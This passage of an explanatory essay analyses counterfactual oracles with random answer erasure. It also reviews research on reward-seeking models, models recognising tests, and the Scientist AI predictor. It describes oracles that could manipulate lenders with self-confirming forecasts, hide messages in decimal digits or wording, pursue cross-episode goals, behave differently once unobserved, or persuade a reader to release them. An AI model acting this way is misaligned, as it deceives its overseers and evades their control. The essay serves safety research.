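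The participant concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Someone replied that this was too absolute, since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. The discussion then led to a rule that prevents this chain of events. Whenever the draw erases the answer of an oracle that looks N days ahead, people stop using all oracles for N days. After an erasure on day 50, nobody consults an oracle until day 80, so no message on day 75 can create the AI early. The AI arises on day 100, too late to affect the outcome of the question from day 50. When no erasure occurs, people can use oracles as often as they like.

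If each question has its own draw, 50 questions a day at an ε of 1% would produce an erasure about every two days. With 30-day pauses, the oracles would then be available only about 6% of the time. One draw for each day's questions would put erasures about 100 days apart and raise availability to about 77%. Insurance could compensate customers for the time the oracles are unavailable. Everyone with an oracle has to observe the pause, though, including people whose own answers were not erased.

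Even if everyone observed a pause, the question from day 75 would still be unsafe, because the hostile AI arises by itself within the 30 days the question covers. Shorter forecasts reduce this risk. If the chance of a takeover is a constant 1% a month, it is about 11% over a year but only about 0.03% over a day. However, one day is too short for a forecast that a lender can use or for research that takes a month.

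Another entry in *Contest* proposed limiting what people can learn from the predicted messages. The oracle produces 100 messages, of which perhaps ten come from hostile AIs, and people see only a blurred summary. With the blurring, replacing any one message changes the probability of each possible summary by no more than 1%. Ten hostile messages can therefore raise the probability of a harmful summary by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.1. Dai objected that this would rule out many of the most desirable uses, including all of his own entries. For example, the summary could report roughly how many messages sounded panicked but couldn't reproduce a research paper.

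## Whether good behaviour on erased answers carries over to answers that are read

The oracle is graded only on erased answers, but people benefit only from the answers they read. Good behaviour might carry over in the sense that the oracle gives the same kinds of answers when people read them, or in the stronger sense that those answers also have the same effects. Random erasure can guarantee that the answers match, but their effects can't match because erased answers have none.

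### A random sample of the answers

Christiano's argument that the answers match, in his post on Arbital about training data, depends only on the draw. If the oracle commits to its answer before the draw and can't foresee the result, the erased episodes are a random sample of all episodes. For any answer o,

P(o | E) = P(E | o) · P(o) / P(E) = ε · P(o) / ε = P(o)

so each answer is as common in erased episodes as in read ones. If 2% of the oracle's answers contain some mistake, about 2% of the hidden answers do, and so do about 2% of the answers that people read. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on its training data "really must behave well on test data".

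The argument applies however the oracle works, even if the oracle tries to behave differently when it has readers. Suppose it guesses from the style of a question whether people will read the answer. It guesses "yes" 60% of the time, and whenever it does, it forecasts 97% for a sound company. The guess is independent of the draw, so 60% of the forecasts that reach the grader are also 97%, and each is penalised by about 0.86 more than an honest 4%.

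A system trained in the ordinary way may learn a pattern that holds only in its training examples. If the examples are a random sample, however, a pattern can be unique to them only by chance, so Christiano thought such patterns were unlikely to make a human-level learner misbehave in any predictable way.

None of this covers what an answer does once somebody reads it. In the experiment with 26 companies, from *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), the network gave a company the same forecast whether the answer was erased or read, but the forecast's error vanished only in episodes where the answer was erased. *Performative Learning Theory* includes the case of a model that learns from a sample its predictions don't affect and is then used on a population that reacts to them. In one of its examples, a job centre predicts which job seekers face long-term unemployment and sends them on training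 courses. If the courses work, many of those people soon find jobs, and the predictions turn out wrong. In the theory's worst case, the whole population reacts in whatever way makes the predictions least accurate.

A worse problem arises when several answers are equally accurate. Suppose the oracle adds a comment to each forecast. "The risk is 4%, about normal for this industry" and "The risk is 4%, twice last year's figure" may both be true, and they score the same if the grader compares only the figure with the outcome, but lenders may react to them differently. If the oracle uses the alarming comment in 30% of its erased answers, it also uses it in about 30% of the answers people read, as Christiano's argument predicts. The score can't discourage this, because the oracle is scored only on erased answers, which lenders never see.

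Numerical answers can have the same problem. A forecast of 4.001% instead of 4% adds only 0.0000000001 to the expected penalty, so an oracle that reports many decimal places could encode a message in the last few. Rounding prevents this. Long answers such as essays leave far more room for choice, and no simple rounding rule exists for them.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose someone inspects the erased answers once their outcomes are in, and counts as a fault anything the inspection can recognise, such as a forecast that is far too high or a sentence designed to frighten people. With ε at 1%, 100,000 questions give about 1,000 erased answers and 99,000 read ones. If the true fault rate is f, the chance of finding no faults in the erased answers is

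(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. A clean record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault rate is no higher than 0.3%. At that rate, people would have read about 297 faulty answers.

Counting the faulty answers shows the same limit. Each has a 1% chance of erasure, so on average people read 99 of them before the draw erases one. Half the time, people read at least the first 69, and about one time in 20 they read at least the first 298.

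Asking more questions doesn't reduce this number. It lowers the fault rate that a clean record allows, but it raises the number of read answers just as fast. The limit on faulty answers that people may have read is about 3(1 − ε)/ε, however many questions they asked:

| Erasure probability | Fault rate possible after 100,000 questions | Faulty answers people may have read | Average number read before one is erased |
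|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 297 | 99 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 27 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.006% | 3 | 1 |

For bankruptcy forecasts, 297 bad answers in 99,000 may be tolerable, since human analysts probably do worse. But even one fault matters if nobody can undo the damage or if the fault ends the correction process. A message that persuades its reader to release the oracle would do both, and at an ε of 1% the first such message has a 99% chance of going to a person. To be 95% sure of catching that message during grading, operators would have to erase 95% of all answers.

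Finding a fault also doesn't remove it. Suppose the oracle goes wrong only in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 questions. At an ε of 1%, the grader gets an example once in 100,000 questions. If the oracle needs 20 examples to correct itself, roughly as many as the simple learner needs, that takes two million questions, or about 110 years at 50 a day. A better learner could generalise from related cases, but this isn't guaranteed.

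### Stopping the training before people read anything

Given these numbers, operators might want to hide every answer at first. They could collect 300,000 erased answers without a fault, which would bring the possible fault rate down to one in 100,000, then stop training and let people read everything. This would keep people from reading bad answers during training and avoid erasing any answers afterwards.

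But Christiano's guarantee stops holding as soon as the operators make the switch. The erased answers are then all early ones, so they aren't a random sample. One oracle might always answer 4%, while another answers 4% until the switch and 97% afterwards. Both get identical scores however long training lasts. If random erasures continued, the second oracle would get a bad score after about 100 questions on average, and training would start to correct it.

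A model could notice the switch from many clues, such as a later date, questions that mention recent events, or lenders referring to forecasts they read last week. Good behaviour could fail to carry over even if the model has no deliberate plan. The model may have learned to assume that nobody reacts to its forecasts, which was true throughout training but is now false.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein point out that historical records contain no cases in which the oracle's own predictions affected the outcome. Training on these records therefore leaves open what the oracle will do when its predictions start to affect outcomes. They think random erasure could give a different result, because people would probably have read each prediction if it had not been erased.

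Dai warns in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a continually learning oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it adjusts to a change in the world. People would be reading most of its answers during that period.

Operators worried about that could freeze the oracle and still erase a random 1% of its answers. The guarantee is about sampling, so it applies whether or not the oracle learns from the sample. The erasures would then serve only as an audit, and the operators would have to decide what to do if they revealed a problem.

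### Different rules with the same answers

An oracle that scores well on hidden answers could be following any of several rules. Hudson and Treutlein mainly consider an oracle trained on historical records, and three rules fit those records equally well. The oracle could learn to predict the real world, including the effects of its own answer. It could learn to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Or it could become consequence-blind, which means it ignores any connection between its answer and the world.

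Random erasures rule out some of these possibilities. An oracle that predicts the real world and picks the most accurate self-confirming answer would forecast 97% for the sound company, and the grader would penalise it heavily. Erasures can't so easily distinguish an oracle that predicts the hidden world from a consequence-blind one, since both answer 4%.

To show that predicting a counterfactual world differs from being consequence-blind, Hudson and Treutlein use the question of who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. People know the fight is fictional, but they may still choose an answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise make a prediction about a world where nobody reads its answer, while taking into account that somebody in this world probably will. Given two equally accurate sentences to accompany its 4% estimate, it could pick the one whose effect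 better serves its goals. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it also makes the oracle consequence-blind.

The counterfactual could be in the oracle's objective or in its beliefs. Erasure trains an oracle with a counterfactual objective, which correctly believes that people will read its answer but aims only at the score it would get if they didn't. An oracle with counterfactual beliefs believes that nobody will read its answer. That would be safer but much harder to achieve, because developers would need to find and remove the model's knowledge of its own role, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work that role out. Hudson and Treutlein note that a fact as basic as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for the model to infer its role.

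A consequence-blind oracle that predicts the real world has a different problem. Its model of the world may include a machine that sends the lenders a forecast, without identifying that machine as the oracle itself. To predict the company's fate, the oracle then has to predict that forecast, which means modelling a copy of itself that is modelling another copy, and so on. If this process settles on an answer, the answer will be self-confirming. It could still be 97%, even though nobody chose it for its effects.

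Other oracles can also undo the benefit of predicting a hidden world. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own prediction is hidden and that people will read the other's. In the company experiment's market, where investors who read a forecast of o turned a profit of 6 into 4.2 + 0.6o, the two oracles' best answers would be

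o₁ = 4.2 + 0.6o₂ and o₂ = 4.2 + 0.6o₁

and both equal 10.5, the self-confirming profit that erasure was supposed to avoid. A comment under Dai's post suggests the repair, which is for all the developers to use the same random draw, so that every oracle's answer is hidden at once. Competing companies might not agree to that.

Hudson and Treutlein give one reason to hope that training produces a harmless rule. An oracle that maximises its expected score must estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best. An oracle that just reports its estimates can skip the second step, and under a proper scoring rule it scores just as well in training. Simplicity therefore favours plain reporting, which also gives the oracle no reason to pick one self-confirming forecast over another. The argument seems persuasive for a single number but is weaker for essays, where the oracle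 has to choose between wordings anyway.

They also distinguish wanting to make an accurate forecast from wanting a forecast already made to come true. Suppose an oracle gives a company a 4% risk of failure in January, and in June someone asks it about the company's credit. An oracle that wants January's forecast to come true has a reason to make its June answer reassuring. If training never gives the oracle a chance to influence the outcome of an earlier forecast, the two motives earn the same score.

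### Whether training selects the intended goal

Hubinger thought a system was unlikely to learn the intended goal. In the *Contest* thread, he wrote that anyone who expects to train an agent to behave as a counterfactual oracle is "already screwed", because most mesa-optimizers would care about more than the counterfactual case. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for the answer that best serves some goal, which may differ from the goal of its training.

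The most natural such goal may be accuracy in every episode, whether the answer is read or erased. For the sound company, an oracle with this goal would forecast 97% if ε were below about 1.1%, and 4% otherwise. For the company with an even chance of failure, whose lenders panic at 60%, it would forecast 60% unless ε were above roughly 89%, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict.

Training pushes against this only weakly. In erased episodes, the forecast of 60% is penalised just 0.01 more than the honest one, while the difference between the two penalties varies from case to case by about 0.10. It takes about 400 erased forecasts for companies like this one before the honest rule's advantage is two standard deviations above zero. At an ε of 1%, getting 400 erased forecasts takes 40,000 questions, and people would read the other 39,600 answers.

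This argument is about what training selects, which is the kind of argument Christiano wanted. Dai asked whether Christiano's picture of training left out regularisers, which penalise complicated models, and Christiano thought they made little difference. They may matter more here, because when two rules score equally on every hidden answer, a preference for simple models could be the only thing that decides between them.

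Christiano also doubted that operators needed to concentrate on erasures. Developers normally gather a record of outcomes first and then look for the model that predicts it best. No candidate gets credit for outcomes it would have caused, because the outcomes were recorded while other versions of the model were in use. He agreed that repeating this process leads to a self-confirming answer, but asked why that was bad. One reason is that, as in the bankruptcy example, retraining on forecasts that people have read could ruin sound companies without any planning by the model.

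Research from late 2026 gives arguments from selection a more exact form. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its basic form,

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with relative success

In one experiment, a small model chose among a fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, not on whether it had a particular trait. The trait still became more common when it tended to occur in good actions, and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones.

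*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to predict how reinforcement learning, or training by reward, will change a language model. Its two inputs are how common a behaviour is before training and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single training run, the predicted gains in reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. The method also predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour.

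Under these equations, if the alarming sentence is unrelated to the oracle's accuracy, its covariance with the score is zero, and it stays about as common as it was at the start. Now suppose it tends to accompany slightly better forecasts, perhaps because the model learned both habits from the same careful analysts. In the replicator equation, a steady advantage raises the log of the odds at a steady rate. If training raises the log odds by 2 in total, a sentence that began in 20% of answers ends up in 65% of them, even though nobody rewarded the sentence itself and the hidden answers never frightened any lenders.

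Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a wider framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to check claims like Hubinger's before an oracle goes into use, at least for traits they can recognise in its answers. It would not detect a goal that changes no graded answer, because that goal would have no covariance with the grades.

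Training on erased answers does not reward a model for influencing readers, but the model may still learn to do so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that this would most likely happen through search. A model that compares possible predictions by their expected scores may take each prediction's influence into account, even if its developers never trained it on the results of that influence.

### Goals that reach into later episodes

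An oracle might also accept a worse score now to get better scores later. Hudson and Treutlein describe two goals that could lead to this. An oracle with the goal of maximising total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one with the goal of minimising total error would do best if people stopped asking questions.

Suppose the supplier's question in the earlier example comes a month after the company's, in its own episode. Announcing 30% for the company still adds about 0.07 to the penalty if the forecast goes to the grader. If people read the forecast instead, it takes about 0.23 off the expected penalty on the supplier's question. At an ε of 1%, an oracle that adds up its penalties over both months expects to lose 0.0007 on the company and gain 0.0023 on the supplier. Raising ε doesn't help until it reaches about 70%, because the loss and the gain both depend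 on the chance of being graded.

Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the method. In the comments on Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer described an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds in an episode and completely randomises it when it fails. Each decision depends only on the latest episode. After enough time, though, the surviving model will be one that succeeds in every future episode, and one way to do that is to make future episodes easy.

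Hubinger made a similar point about population-based training, in which developers run many copies of a model and replace the least successful with altered versions of the best. This directly rewards success over many episodes. In the supplier example, a copy that always exaggerates has an average penalty of about 0.12 for each pair of graded forecasts, while an honest copy has about 0.29, so the developers would keep the exaggerator. This result requires each copy to serve its own companies and lenders. If all the copies forecast for the same market, one copy's exaggeration makes the supplier easier to predict for every copy, but only that copy is penalised for exaggerating.

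Dai thought that gradient descent would behave differently. When the grader gets the exaggerated forecast of 30%, the update moves the forecast towards 4%. The lower penalty on the supplier comes in another episode, where the update gives no credit to the company's forecast. Ofer accepted that the argument about randomised models didn't apply to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods. Another participant added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly.

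Hubinger still found it plausible that ordinary training would produce goals that extend across episodes, because such goals might be simpler or easier to find. Dai replied that a model probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and that gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the model cared only about the current question. Hubinger thought current reinforcement learning offers no such control, because a model learns how much to value later steps within an episode but not how to value the next episode. If its actions in one episode can affect another, he thought, the natural generalisation is to plan across episodes too. Dai answered that a forecaster trained by supervised learning needn't have several steps in an episode, so it has no habit of planning across steps to extend.

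For exaggerated figures, Dai seems to have the better argument, because exaggeration lowers the oracle's score whenever the answer is graded. But when choosing an alarming sentence over a reassuring one would raise the oracle's later scores without lowering its current one, gradient descent does nothing to discourage that choice. Hubinger's remark in *Contest* that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between optimisers with single-episode and cross-episode goals fits that case well.

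Even an oracle that cares about only one question might cooperate with copies of itself. If it reasons that the copies will make the same choice it does, it may accept a slightly worse answer as part of a policy that benefits them all. Hudson and Treutlein think a capable oracle that reasons this way could behave normally on every training example. They consider it plausible that training produces oracles that care only about the current question, but they know of no way to make that more likely.

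### Evidence from models that think about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bears on part of this dispute. It reports experiments on whether language models do what they believe their grader rewards, even when their users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

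Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and developers who value honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

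| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed much less during training. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted 33 points in the grader's favour before training that taught it to cheat on tests, and 86 points afterwards.

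The size of the effect probably depends on the model and its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest why results might differ. Seeking reward works on many kinds of task, so more varied training makes it more likely to prevail over habits that work on only one. If that is right, an oracle trained only on bankruptcies is less likely to become a reward-seeker than one trained to answer anything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that fit training about equally well, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

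Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognises when it is in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI researchers found that models near the end of capabilities training sometimes reasoned about their situation so elaborately that it was hard to tell whether they had concluded they were in training. A model may also correctly recognise an alignment test but mistakenly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions.

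Much of this is less of a concern for a counterfactual oracle under random erasure. A model that aims only to maximise its score has a good reason to answer 4%, since any answer might be graded. If it wrongly classes an answer as ungraded and forecasts carelessly, it will be just as careless on the erased answers, where training can correct it. Both protections disappear if the operators freeze the oracle and stop erasing answers. The model may then infer that no grader remains, and Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker's behaviour to diverge from its developers' intentions in that situation. Random erasure also doesn't address a model that would tamper with the grader rather than forecast well.

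None of these studies tests a counterfactual oracle. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed the grader rewards, but did not show what a model does when it believes that people will read its answer and no grader will. The company experiment and Armstrong's 2019 simulation used erased answers, but their learners produced a single number and could not recognise a read episode. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on erased answers and then checked whether its read answers are different.

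Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train one model with random erasures throughout and another only on erased answers, then freeze the second. They could then ask both models the same questions, with and without signs that people are about to read the reply. About 280 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in misleading answers from 1% to 5%, but detecting a fault that appears once in 100,000 answers would take far more.

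## Replacing real erasures with modelled ones

Every real erasure leaves somebody without an answer. Several designs avoid this by using a model of the world to estimate what would happen if nobody read the answer, instead of actually hiding it.

In 2019, Armstrong suggested replacing real erasures with modelled ones, alongside his version of the oracle for sequence predictors, which marks each erasure in the history. A predictor with a causal model, meaning a model of what affects what, doesn't need the marker. It can assume an erasure is about to happen and make its best forecast, so a hypothetical erasure replaces the random draw. The predictor needs enough data to learn the model, and the method adds the assumption that the model is right about what an erasure would do.

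But "assuming an erasure" can mean two things. Suppose the only missing forecasts were lost when a banking crisis overloaded the operators' computers, and 12% of companies failed in those weeks. A predictor that looks up what usually happens when a forecast is missing will answer 12%, because a missing forecast is a sign of a crisis. A predictor that removes the forecast from its model of an ordinary day, and changes nothing else, will answer 4%. If a random draw decides which forecasts are erased, the two predictors give the same answer, because the draw has nothing to do with the news.

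The first method has no data to use if no forecast has ever gone missing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI system for a probability as if someone would delete its output immediately. The paper warns that if this scenario contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, it proposes using a second copy of the system to estimate whether showing people the answer would cause harm. This check could block a dangerous answer, but it wouldn't correct an inaccurate one.

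### An oracle that plans with a blank screen

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, worked out a design in which erasures happen only in the oracle's plans:

1. The oracle displays its answers on a screen. It keeps a record of the state of the world before each answer, the answer itself, and the state of the world afterwards.
2. A learning system uses this record to build a function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and whatever is on the screen.
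3. When somebody asks a new question, the oracle sets up a "planning world", a simulation that starts from the present. The screen in this simulation stays blank, whichever answer the oracle is considering.
4. The oracle runs the simulation up to the date the question is about. It rates each possible answer by how well it predicts the simulated outcome, and chooses the best.
5. The oracle displays that answer on the real screen, where people read it.

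If answers are rated by squared error, the best answer is the average simulated outcome after a blank screen, which is 4% for the sound company if the simulation is accurate. Everitt and colleagues drew a counterfactual copy of the world that nobody can observe, and Holtman's oracle computes it. The oracle rates every answer against the simulated outcome after a blank screen, so there is no erasure probability to set and no random draw to predict. The oracle gains nothing by frightening the lenders, because the simulated lenders never see the forecast.

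The second step is the weak point because, as Holtman notes, the learning system has to predict what follows a blank screen, but its record contains no blank screens. Real erasures would supply some, and in this framework they count as exploration, meaning actions a learner occasionally takes to find out what they do. Holtman also suggests using times when the screen showed the answer to some other question, such as a rainfall forecast, from which lenders would learn as little about a company as from a blank screen.

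This substitute has its own problem, because people choose what to ask. If lenders ask only about companies that worry them, the others will be safer on average, and the oracle will learn too low a failure rate. Lenders who ask and get a blank screen may also behave differently from lenders who never asked.

### Several models can fit the same record

The experiment with 26 companies shows how far wrong a learned model could go. One company makes a profit of 6 if investors read nothing and 7.8 if they read a forecast of 6. Suppose the oracle has always forecast 6 for this company, so the record contains only profits of 7.8. At least three models fit:

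| Model | Profit after a forecast of 6 | Profit after a blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts have no effect | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| A blank screen has the same effect as a forecast of zero | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| The true market | 7.8 | 6 |

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general version of this. If predictions affect outcomes and a fixed rule calculates each prediction from the facts of the case, the records alone can't determine what would have happened under a different prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change outcomes, calls this an important obstacle in practice.

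Randomly varying the predictions solves the problem only for predictions that sometimes occur. If the oracle added a little noise to its forecasts, the record would show that raising a forecast by 1 raises the profit by 0.6. It still wouldn't show what a blank screen does, because every forecast would be a number close to 6. To learn that from data without further assumptions, the oracle has to leave the screen blank sometimes.

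Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found two other ways to separate a prediction's effect from everything else. One works when the rule that produces the predictions is more complicated than the direct link between the facts and the outcome. The other works when predictions fall into a few categories, so that similar cases on either side of a boundary get different predictions. Both assume that the prediction's effect simply adds to the effect of the facts, and both require a record of the predictions. In simulations based on census data where none of these conditions held, adding past predictions to a model's inputs made it worse at forecasting the effects of new predictions.

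Holtman recognises that a model, such as a giant lookup table of past states, can fit the record perfectly even if its predictions don't depend on what was on the screen. He proposes preferring simpler models, which he expects to work if the record is large enough, especially if it includes random exploration. Without exploration, that preference could easily lead to a wrong model, such as the first one in the table above, which is the simplest.

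### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing a more ambitious design called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how its predictor should work. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its training never rewards or penalises it for the effects of its answers on the world. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining a broad set of starting assumptions with those records. The records separate facts from claims, so a bank's statement that a company is sound is recorded as something the bank said, and the predictor has to estimate whether the company is sound.

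In this design, a hypothetical release of an answer takes the place of the random draw. People can ask for

P(company fails | do(release q))

which is the chance of failure if somebody released the figure q. The "do" means that the figure was set from outside, whatever the predictor itself would have answered. Normally a forecast of 97% is evidence that a company was already in trouble. After a "do", the figure can change the predictor's estimates of what happens next but not its beliefs about the past.

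For the sound company, an accurate predictor would give a 4% chance of failure if nobody released a forecast, 4% if somebody released a forecast of 4%, and 97% if somebody released a forecast of 50%. An oracle trained on erased episodes is scored only on the first of these. It might learn about the lenders' panic from other data, but scoring would not correct it if it got the panic wrong.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, traces this approach to Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles. In training, the predictor is asked how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, whether or not it would really give that answer. The overview describes getting accurate replies to such questions as an open problem.

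Bengio and colleagues then require that the score, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep not depend on what releasing the predictor's answers did, or on what anyone expects it to do. Developers can penalise the predictor for misestimating how likely a panic is, but not for causing one. One way to arrange this is to split the score into a part about the past and a part about the future, and to stop errors about the future from changing the predictor's estimates about the past. Later observations of an answer's effects can enter only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run.

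Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of this restriction, called consequence-invariance. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and if the oracle forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability. An oracle could steer the number to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and its probabilities would always be correct. But nothing in the starting assumptions distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways. If it pushes right from +5, it must push left from −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from everywhere.

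It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry also doesn't help the sound company, because a 4% chance of failure is not the mirror image of a 96% chance of survival. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, since an imperfect predictor will make lopsided mistakes. They concede that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

### Choosing which answer to release

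Something still has to choose the figure that the lenders see. Bengio and colleagues leave this to a surrounding program, the scaffold, which looks for a figure that remains the predictor's estimate once people have read it:

q = P(company fails | do(release q))

Both 4% and 97% satisfy the equation. The scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the figure with less predicted harm, which is 4%. If no figure satisfies the equation, as in the government bailout example, the scaffold can release whichever comes closest. Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of values instead of one.

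The released figure can therefore differ from a counterfactual oracle's answer. Suppose any low forecast encourages lenders and cuts the company's risk from 4% to 2%. A counterfactual oracle still answers 4%, while the scaffold can release 2%, the risk the lenders wanted to know. But in the market with 26 companies, the only figure that satisfies the equation for the company above is 10.5, the inflated profit that erasure was meant to avoid. To get 6, investors would have to ask what the profit would be if nobody released a forecast.

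### The safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also runs a check called the guardrail. This check uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would still raise the odds of that harm too much, compared with never answering.

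They prove that, at any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is no greater than the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors that fit the training target about equally well. The second is the most that training can multiply this share. If the first is at most one in a billion and the second is at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

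The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes most of what it needs to reach its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't prove it. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of fit would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. The result also requires that nobody has rigged the starting assumptions or the data, and that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were perfect. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee an acceptable total, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

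Bengio and colleagues argue that harmful predictors are rare because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail wrongly approves 100 crucial replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The true share could be vastly larger, because a single error in how a predictor models people's reactions to bad news could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The argument is also weak for harms that take only one bad forecast, such as the ruin of a sound company.

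The bound covers only dangers that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and systems that use the predictor to decide how to act. They also leave open what happens when several predictors affect one another, as with the two oracles that forecast semiconductor prices. The bound also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so if the records contain no sign that lenders panic at 30%, even a perfect predictor will miss the danger and still qualify as safe under the theorem.

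*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, objects that nobody can work out the correct causal model from data without taking actions or making causal assumptions. Bengio and colleagues do make such assumptions, including that whatever governs future events already governs similar events in the past. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data. That could teach the predictor how people generally respond to forecasts, but data on how lenders respond to this particular predictor can't exist before its first release.

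### Real outcomes or a model of them

Real erasures leave people without some answers, but operators can use them without understanding the lenders at all. A modelled erasure takes only computing time, and operators can use one where hiding an answer would be unacceptable, as with a flood warning. But if the model is wrong about what happens when nobody reads the answer, operators will never see an outcome that shows the error, because people read every answer.

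Later training runs cause a further problem. Records from before the first release show what happened when there was no forecast to read, so in a first run the model can learn that the company's profit is 6. If later runs use the latest records without accounting for the published forecasts, the model's answers rise towards 10.5, like those of the retrained forecaster described earlier. They end up at this self-confirming value even though each run uses a fixed dataset and no run rewards influence.

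Keeping the forecasts in the records helps. Between the first two releases, the forecast rises from 6 to 7.8 and the profit from 7.8 to 8.88, which gives the correct effect of 0.6 per unit of forecast. That calculation works only if nothing else in the market changed in the meantime. The records from before the first release also become less relevant with every run.

Developers could also bring influence back through their own choices. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions of the predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release, but commercial developers may find this rule hard to follow. When everyone reads the forecasts, a version that gives sound companies a 97% chance of bankruptcy scores slightly better than one that gives them a 4% chance, so a developer who keeps the more accurate version will keep the one that bankrupts companies.

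### Testing a model with a few real erasures

Operators could combine the two approaches by using a model to produce the answers and hiding a few at random to test the model. Nobody seems to have published this suggestion as a full design, although Holtman's view of real erasures as exploration comes close.

The number of erasures needed depends on the size of the error. Suppose the model predicts an unread profit of 7.8 when the true average is 6, and profits have a standard deviation of 3. About 22 erasures would give an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. If the model predicts a 2% risk of company failure when the true risk is 4%, the same chance of detection requires about 480 erasures. That is nearly half of the 1,000 recommended under the earlier cost model for training an oracle from scratch, so the saving is large only when the errors to be detected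 are large.

Operators could also use the erased outcomes to choose between models. The version that outputs 97% would then score much worse than the version that outputs 4%. This seems compatible with the rule against selecting predictors by their consequences, since a hidden answer has no consequences.

Operators can't use hidden answers to test a predictor's estimates of how people react to an answer they read. To test those, they would have to vary the published forecasts slightly at random, which some users might not accept. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that in credit scoring this would mean assigning interest rates partly at random, which regulation doesn't currently allow. The test with hidden answers also covers only questions whose answers operators are willing to hide. A model that passes on bankruptcies and share prices could still be wrong about floods, where a modelled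 erasure would be most useful.
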